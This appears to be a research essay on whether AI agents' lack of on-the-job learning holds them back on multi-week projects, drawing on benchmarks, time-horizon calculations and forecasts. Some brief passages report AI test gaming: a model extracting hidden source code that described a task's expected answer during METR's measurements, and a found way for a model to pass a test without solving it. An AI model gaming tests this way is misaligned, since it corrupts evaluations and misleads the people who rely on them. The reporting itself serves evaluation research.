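The table shows how many of the 97 tasks each model solved on its first and fourth attempts, and the total over all four. The totals follow from the published success rates.

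| Model | Feedback stored | First attempt | Fourth attempt | All 388 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | None | 6 | No upward trend | 25 |
| Mistral Large | Success or failure | 5 | 14 | 40 |
| Mistral Large | Correct steps after a failure | 9 | 23 | 66 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | None | 22 | No upward trend | 96 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Correct steps after a failure | 26 | 48 | 154 |

The number of tasks solved rose more for Claude Sonnet 5, the stronger model, than for Mistral Large, but Sonnet's proportional gain was smaller. If Sonnet had stayed at its first-attempt level, it would have solved 104 tasks in total instead of 154, which gives a learning multiplier of 1.48. This multiplier can't be compared with those for people on a project, because the agent faced the same 97 situations every time.

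The tests also suggest that stored lessons helped little, if at all, on tasks the agent had not seen. Every agent tried all 97 tasks once before repeating any. By the later tasks in that first round, the store held dozens of lessons from other tasks, yet agents with a store did about as well in the round as agents without one. Tablan and colleagues think this is because each task depends on its own rule. That may be right, but it leaves open whether stored lessons can help an agent get better at new cases in the way people do.

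Corrections often failed even on repeated tasks. Mistral Large without a store never solved 84 of the 97 tasks. With corrections, it solved 22 of those at least once but failed the other 62 on every attempt, although it had seen the correct steps after each failure. It might have written a poor rule, failed to find it again, or not applied it properly. After solving a task, it failed on the next attempt about a third of the time, compared with 17 percent for Claude Sonnet 5.

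Mistral Large was less likely to fail again after a success when it learned only from its own results. This happened after 12 percent of its successes. But it had far fewer successes, and they were probably on easier tasks.

Stored lessons have an advantage over human experience because another agent can use them immediately. Mistral Large's success rate rose from 6 to 29 percent with rules written by Claude Sonnet 5, but only to 17 percent with its own. Claude Sonnet 5's rate rose from 25 to 31 percent with Mistral Large's rules. A company could therefore use one agent's mistakes to teach many others. At the call centre and the windshield company, by contrast, each newcomer had to learn most of the job through their own experience.

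The tests ran each condition only once and gave every agent perfectly accurate feedback, which real customers and managers don't.

Other research on stored lessons has found both benefits and risks. Tablan and colleagues describe ReasoningBank, a 2025 system that draws general strategies from successes and failures, as judged by a language model. It improved results on web and coding tests. MemCollab, a 2026 study they cite, found that giving one model another's memories could make it perform worse than with no memory, because the memories included habits that suited only the model that produced them. They also cite Zahn and Chana, who found that models lost 60 percent of the facts in their context when software compacted it.

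### From eight hours to ten days

If people learn during a task and agents don't, people should benefit more from extra time. Wijk, Lin and colleagues tested this in *RE-Bench* (2024) by comparing agents with 61 human experts on seven open-ended problems in AI research engineering, such as making training code run faster. The experts worked for up to eight hours on a problem.

| Total time per problem | Result |
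|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best agents scored four times as high as the experts |
| 8 hours | The experts scored slightly higher than the best agents |
| 32 hours | The experts scored twice as high as the best agents |

The 32-hour result is weak evidence that people learn and agents don't, because it combined separate attempts and kept the best score. For people, this was like taking the best result from four experts who worked eight hours each. No expert spent 32 hours getting to know one problem. The change between two and eight hours is more informative, because each expert was working continuously. Even there, some of the gain must come from having more time to write and test code. A person may spend most of the first two hours understanding the problem, whereas the agents could produce and test solutions many times faster.

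The agents used models from 2024, so the point at which people overtook them is out of date. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system at the software company Salesforce that worked for ten days and reproduced a published result about training AI models with slightly outdated data. A person looked in once a day.

No context window could hold the whole ten days, so the system kept everything important in files. A main agent ran at intervals. Each time, it read a short summary of the current state, decided what to do, gave work to other agents and updated the summary before stopping. It never read more than forty lines of any log. Its context restarted 47 times, and it continued from the files each time.

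One episode resembles the experts' work in *RE-Bench*. The agents had to make a large model train on a single computer node, and after three unguided sessions each training step still took 958 seconds. The main agent then listed six possible causes in order of likelihood, and every half hour it used the latest measurements to tell a worker agent what to try next. Within one session, the time per step fell to 180 seconds. The written list of guesses and results helped the agents find the cause when more time had not. Cheaper agents could then read the recipe and use it.

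In another episode, notes were not enough. A worker agent that was supposed to watch a running job until it finished stopped early, leaving expensive hardware idle. The system added a rule to every worker's instructions, but the mistake happened again. It then changed the software so that a worker in charge of a running job could not stop, and the problem did not return. Like the redesigned parts at the car plant, this fix worked because nobody had to remember it.

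Starting without memories was sometimes useful. Before important decisions, an agent with no history of the project reviewed the plan and the evidence. In 30 reviews, these agents found 7 critical problems, including a way for a model to pass a test without solving the task. A human colleague who had spent a week on the plan might have missed them.

Nijkamp and colleagues call what happened "accumulation, not learning" and describe the campaign as an existence proof. It shows that an agent can stay on track for ten days, but not how often that would happen. They didn't run the same campaign without the files, so it also doesn't show how much the files contributed. The system asked for help 25 times and left nine decisions to the person. It kept the answers in a file and read them every time it woke, so some of the judgement it relied on was human. The result was also already published, so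 the agents knew what success should look like, which people on a new project often don't.

### Which parts of ramp-up can text replace?

The table sorts what newcomers learn by how well text seems to replace it. The ratings are judgements, because none of these studies tested the parts of ramp-up separately.

| What a newcomer learns | How well text can replace it | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
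| Facts in documents and code | Well, if the agent finds the right passage and applies it | Moderate: agents depend on this every day, but often failed the bank tasks even with the right documents |
| The right response to a recurring situation | Partly, if someone supplies the correct answer | Moderate: two models improved, in one set of tests by the memory system's seller |
| What the team has tried and why it made its decisions | Fairly well, if someone records the reasons at the time | Weak: one successful ten-day campaign, and known losses from summaries |
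| Local knowledge that nobody has written down | Only after the agent asks or finds out for itself | Weak: mainly what developers said in METR's first trial |
| Fluency from repetition | The agent may not need it | Weak: no direct comparison with people |
| Judgement and taste from many cases | Poorly so far | Weak: Patel's experience, and no clear benefit on unseen bank tasks |

How much each row matters depends on the job. The obstacles that Google's new developers named include learning a new technology, poor documentation and finding an expert. The first largely disappears for an agent, because current models can already work with most widely used technologies. Poor documentation affects an agent at least as much as a person. Finding an expert is easy if the agent can send messages and people answer them, but the agent may not realise that it needs to ask.

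Some judgement can be turned into text without anyone having to explain it, as with the customer-support assistant built on past conversations. The company that used it had many written conversations and could see which had gone well. A team starting a new four-week project has almost no such examples, and the project may be over before it has collected enough.

For a well-documented software project, notes and reading could plausibly replace more than half of what an experienced newcomer learns in the first month. For work like editing Patel's podcast, the fraction is probably well below half. An agent that replaced half of the learning would not necessarily produce half of the missing output, because the other half may include an unwritten rule that the work must follow to be usable.

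## How far does the lack of learning set agents back on multi-week tasks?

If learning only makes people faster, agents that don't learn would probably be a few months behind the current trend on month-long projects. If some of the work requires skill that people can acquire only on the project, the trend could level off at tasks of a few weeks, however capable the models become. Measurements now reach tasks of about one working week, which is too short to show which case is closer to the truth.

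### From a learning multiplier to months of delay

METR times skilled people who are new to the task, so its task lengths reflect whatever those people learn as they work. Over four weeks, a newcomer who starts at 40 percent of full output has a learning multiplier of 1.32, which means she does as much work as she would in 5.3 weeks at her first-day speed. An agent that never improved would have to do the full 5.3 weeks' worth to finish the same task.

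If time horizons keep growing exponentially, we can convert this handicap into a delay. Suppose the horizon is h weeks today and doubles every d months. It reaches T weeks after d × log₂(T/h) months, and M × T weeks after d × log₂(MT/h) months. The difference is

delay = log₂(M) × d

The delay doesn't depend on today's horizon, and it depends on the project's length only through the multiplier M. If the horizon doubles every four months, an M of 1.32 sets agents back 0.4 doublings, or 1.6 months.

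| Multiplier | Where it comes from | Delay (months) | Delay if notes replace half the gain (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.09 | Experienced newcomer, 4 weeks | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 1.32 | Newcomer starting at 40%, 4 weeks | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| 1.76 | Newcomer starting at 40%, 13 weeks | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| 2.5 | Newcomer starting at 40%, upper limit | 5.3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | Lowest contractor-maintainer ratio | 9.3 | 2.9 |
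| 18 | Highest contractor-maintainer ratio | 16.7 | 3.7 |

The bottom two rows would apply to a whole project only if the agent had to get oriented again for every small task, as the contractors did for their short fixes.

For the last column, suppose notes give the agent a fraction f of the gain that a person gets from learning. The agent's multiplier is then 1 + f(M − 1), and the remaining handicap is M / (1 + f(M − 1)). If f is one half, a multiplier M of 1.32 leaves a handicap of 1.32/1.16, or 1.14. At that f, the handicap stays below 2 however large M is, so the delay is always less than one doubling time. Good notes therefore save the most time on projects with a large M.

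The handicap also lowers an agent's chance of success on a given project. In Kwa and colleagues' formula for time horizons, the odds of success are (h/t)^β, where h is the agent's 50 percent horizon and t is the length of the task. They found that agents' 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50 percent horizons, and a factor of five gives a β of about 0.86. Making a task 1.32 times as long would then lower an agent's chance of success from 50 to 44 percent, and making it 2.5 times as long would lower it to 31 percent. Someone who watched an agent attempt one or two projects would be unlikely to notice a drop of 6 percentage points.

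### What the conversion assumes

The calculation is an illustration, and it depends most on the assumption that extra first-day work makes a project harder for an agent, not just longer. This assumption is wrong for a backlog of separate insurance claims. An agent working three times as fast as a person would finish 5.3 weeks of such work in under two weeks. The assumption is more reasonable for a project where each additional step is another chance to make a mistake that ruins the rest.

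The trend also already includes part of the delay, because a person who spends a week on a task learns during that week. The multiplier is 1.09 for one-week tasks and 1.32 for four-week tasks, so going from one to the other adds a factor of only 1.21, or 1.1 months of delay.

The size of the setback also depends on the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, a multiplier of 1.32 would set agents back 2.8 months instead of 1.6.

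The conversion also assumes that every doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026) tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Difficulty for the models hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but outside that range it rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If difficulty also hardly rises across some range of tasks that take weeks, the delay would be shorter than the formula gives, and if it rises steeply there, the delay would be longer.

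Errors in the human times may be larger than the effect of learning. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a four-month doubling time, that equals 4.8 months of progress, three times the delay from a multiplier of 1.32. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, because a constant error shifts the whole trend without changing its slope. A constant handicap from not learning would also leave the slope unchanged. But ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which could change the slope.

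### If some of the work needs learned skill

In the *constant-factor model* used so far, an agent that doesn't learn can still finish a project if it has enough extra general ability. In a *required-skill model*, some steps, such as dating the museum's photographs, are impossible without skill that comes from working on the project.

Suppose that each week of a project has a 10 percent chance of including such a step. An agent with frozen weights could then complete at most 0.9^T of all T-week projects, which is 90 percent of one-week projects, 66 percent of four-week ones and 25 percent of 13-week ones. Better general ability can't raise these limits. The agent's 50 percent horizon can never exceed

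log(0.5) / log(0.9) = 6.6 weeks

The next table starts with an agent whose horizon, without a handicap, would be one week and would double every four months. The constant-factor column applies a multiplier of 1.32 throughout. The required-skill column combines the weekly 10 percent risk with the success formula and a β of 0.86.

| Months from now | No handicap (weeks) | Constant factor (weeks) | Required skill (weeks) |
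|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 8 | 4 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| 16 | 16 | 12 | 4.0 |
| 24 | 64 | 48 | 5.5 |
| 32 | 256 | 194 | 6.2 |

The two models give the same horizon at the start, and after eight months they still differ by less than the possible error in human times. After 16 months, the constant-factor model's horizon is three times as long as the other's. An unbroken trend up to one week is therefore compatible with either model.

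Notes would also help in the required-skill model. If they halved the weekly risk from 10 percent to 5, the limit would rise from 6.6 weeks to 13.5. At a weekly risk of 20 percent, the limit would be 3.1 weeks. These percentages are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones, which surely vary between kinds of work.

A flattening trend would not prove that the agents lacked learning, because the same curve could come from any weakness that persisted from one model to the next, such as poor judgement about which approach is worth trying.

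### What the newest measurements cover

In May 2026, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The next month, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how it counted cheating. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

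METR updated its measurements in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news article that cites The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

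At that pace, the horizon would grow from 40 hours to a working month of 167 hours in a little over seven months, or by about mid-2027. Kwa and colleagues originally projected that it would reach a month between mid-2028 and mid-2031. The extra factor of 1.21 for learning between the first and fourth weeks would add about a month.

However, Faisal reports that most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates. The time recorded when someone does a task includes any speed-up from learning, but someone estimating the time may picture either a steady pace or an increasing one, and there is no record to check. We therefore can't tell how much human learning a "working week" on the new tasks includes.

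METR also added some tasks that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's reporting. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

This seems to support the required-skill model, since METR's staff presumably learned what makes an evaluation useful by designing many of them. A skilled person in their first week at METR might fail the same task. But at least some of the missing skill can come from general training, because newer models have improved without learning on the job at METR. METR calls Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

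### Results from real work at AI companies

METR's tasks are self-contained, but employees at an AI company give agents work that depends on the company's own code and earlier decisions. *Research acceleration*, from OpenAI, estimates how often agents completed OpenAI researchers' tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours.

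The odds of success therefore rose by a factor of 2.9 on the shorter tasks and 3.6 on the longer ones. If a lack of learned skill were already holding agents back on the longer tasks, we would expect a smaller rise there. But a limit that affects tasks of several weeks would hardly show at eight hours.

Agents succeeded on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35 percent of those that involved launching them and 25 percent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. Code for those systems may depend more on knowledge specific to OpenAI, or it may be harder to write.

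In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses these data and similar figures from Google to argue that METR's trend greatly overstates what agents can do in practice. He puts the 80 percent horizon on real work at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's trend are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

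OpenAI's two October success rates give a similar result. If success keeps falling with task length at the rate seen between those two groups of tasks, the 80 percent horizon is about 16 minutes and the 50 percent horizon is a little over two hours. A working week is roughly 18 times as long as the 50 percent horizon, which coincidentally matches the highest contractor-maintainer ratio. If missing project knowledge explained the whole gap, it would set agents back by almost 17 months, assuming the horizon doubles every four months.

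Missing knowledge probably doesn't explain all of it. Employees write vaguer requests than METR does, and they may estimate how long a task would take someone who already knows the code. The agents at OpenAI may also have differed from the ones METR tested. Naam notes that METR expected a gap of up to ten times between skilled outsiders and people who know the field.

Naam also writes that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. This claim is more relevant to the choice between the two models, because a constant handicap would leave the growth rate unchanged. A widening gap is therefore evidence against the constant-factor model. But the claim covers only one company over four months, and an 80 percent horizon of 16 minutes mostly reflects failures on short tasks. People learn little about a project in 16 minutes,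 so slow progress on such tasks must have a cause other than the lack of learning, unless the tasks require knowledge that staff had built up beforehand.

### Projects that lasted for days or weeks

Two examples from July 2026 are closer to multi-week length. In one, agents took 11 days to port Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, under human supervision. In the other, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*). The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

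The Bun port fits the constant-factor model, because agents finished a long project while their weights stayed fixed. But porting means reproducing software that already exists, so the agents could settle many questions about the new program by checking the old one. The supervisors could also learn during the 11 days and pass on what they learned. The finished port doesn't show whether an unsupervised agent could have done every step.

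The research projects fit the required-skill model better, because more engineering would not have made the results acceptable. But the original authors had already spent a long time on their questions, and nobody gave the same questions to capable researchers new to them, who might have done equally poor work. The agents may also have lacked research judgement that people already have when they start a project. Two projects are too few to separate these explanations.

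METR's comparison of agents and people on the NanoGPT speedrun measures output more clearly. In this contest, volunteers try to train a small language model as fast as possible, and over 82 recorded improvements they cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that people needed roughly 16 hours of work, worth about $2,500, for each further 1 percent gain in speed.

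METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each for computing and running costs to improve on a record set in March 2026. At the human rate, that money would buy an improvement of about 4 percent. The best two models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, achieved about 1 and 1.5 percent. METR has generally found that agents are cheaper than people for small improvements but fall behind as the budget grows.

The contributors METR interviewed said they spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. A failed idea can teach someone what to try next, so learning may explain part of their advantage. But they already knew the contest well when the comparison began, and METR considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain. The result reflects what people learned over months in the contest as well as any difference in originality or skill.

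### When might agents learn on the job?

The lack of learning would matter less if continual learning arrived before agents were otherwise ready for month-long projects. In his June 2025 essay, Patel gave a 50 percent chance that by 2032 AI systems would learn on the job as people do. His position is close to the required-skill model.

Greenblatt argued in 2025 that other weaknesses usually stop agents before their lack of learning does. At the time, agents could not match what a software engineer does in three hours, and he blamed this mostly on confusion and poor performance as agents. Agents can now complete much longer tasks. If those other weaknesses keep shrinking and learning doesn't improve, his argument implies that the lack of learning will eventually become the main obstacle. He also expected AI systems to automate AI research completely before they could learn from experience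 as efficiently as the best people do.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario, expected this automation to bring continual learning much sooner. In 2025 he gave it a 50 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2028. He reasoned that AI systems would first become better than people at coding, probably in early 2028, and would then speed up research so much that an advance that had seemed due in 2032 would come later in 2028. By the time he made this forecast, he had already moved his median date for an explosive acceleration of AI progress from 2027 to 2028, partly because agents had turned out slightly less capable than he had expected.

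In November 2026, METR published a study of Anthropic's internal data that bears on the first part of this argument. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks nearly twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty.

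According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The new estimate is closer to what Kokotajlo's argument requires. But before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, and Anthropic's researchers still used AI mainly as an assistant. Naam also mentions an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano suggesting that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration.

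Even if the pace of progress really doubled, that alone would not bring continual learning by Kokotajlo's date, the end of 2028. If continual learning was still six years away at the old pace, which roughly fits Patel's forecast, doubling the pace would bring it in three years, in late 2029. Meeting Kokotajlo's date would require nearly three times the old pace, or further acceleration. Faster progress on tasks that software can check may also do little for learning on the job, where feedback is often vague or late.

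The forecasts may partly be about different things. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI timelines, distinguishes an agent that can use a very long context without much loss of quality from one that can learn an unfamiliar job. He thought the first would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. He thought the second would require training each agent on the obscure things it encounters, and he gave no date for it. A company could therefore announce continual learning and still sell an agent that never develops the museum cataloguer's skill with dates.

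Some experimental methods do change a model's weights while it is in use. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes two from Google researchers. Titans adds a memory component that updates its own weights in response to surprising input. Hope updates some parts of the model quickly, so they adapt fast, and others slowly, so they retain what they have learned for longer.

In one test, models had to learn two rare languages in turn, Manchu and Kalamang. With ordinary in-context learning, they largely lost the first language once they started on the second. A version with three of Hope's memory levels kept nearly all of its original performance. A month-long project needs this kind of lasting gain, but the models were small. The largest Titans model had 760 million weights, and the largest model built entirely on Hope had 1.3 billion.

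Cost is another obstacle. A provider saves money by serving many customers at once with one copy of a model, which is harder if each customer's copy has learned something different. Nesov expects the first products to avoid this problem by changing at most 1% of the weights. According to the essay, early uses will probably involve updates that a provider calculates once and many people share, and perhaps models that a large company pays to keep trained on its own code and messages. A four-week project with a small team might be among the last uses to become affordable.

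Forecasts for particular jobs suggest that task length is a poor guide to which work agents will manage first. In *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026), an Epoch AI employee tried to hand three of his own or his colleagues' tasks to AI agents and estimated when the agents would succeed.

| Task | Human time | 50% chance of success by |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild an interactive website for an economic model | Several days | Late 2027 |
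| Move a finished article to two websites | About 2 hours | Mid-2028 |
| Write an article from supplied data, with two rounds of comments | Not given | Late 2028 or early 2029 |

He expected agents to succeed first at the longest task with a stated time, because it was well-defined software work. The article was harder, even though the agent could read earlier posts and received about forty comments. The comments led to some fixes, but new problems appeared, and he decided it would be easier to rewrite the piece himself. He thought better continual learning would help future agents pick up his preferences.

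Agents may be able to do the software task sooner than these dates. He expected them to reach a horizon of about one day by the end of 2026, and METR's November figure is about five times that. He saw no trend to extrapolate for the article, so the longer horizon is little help in predicting when an agent will write one he would publish.
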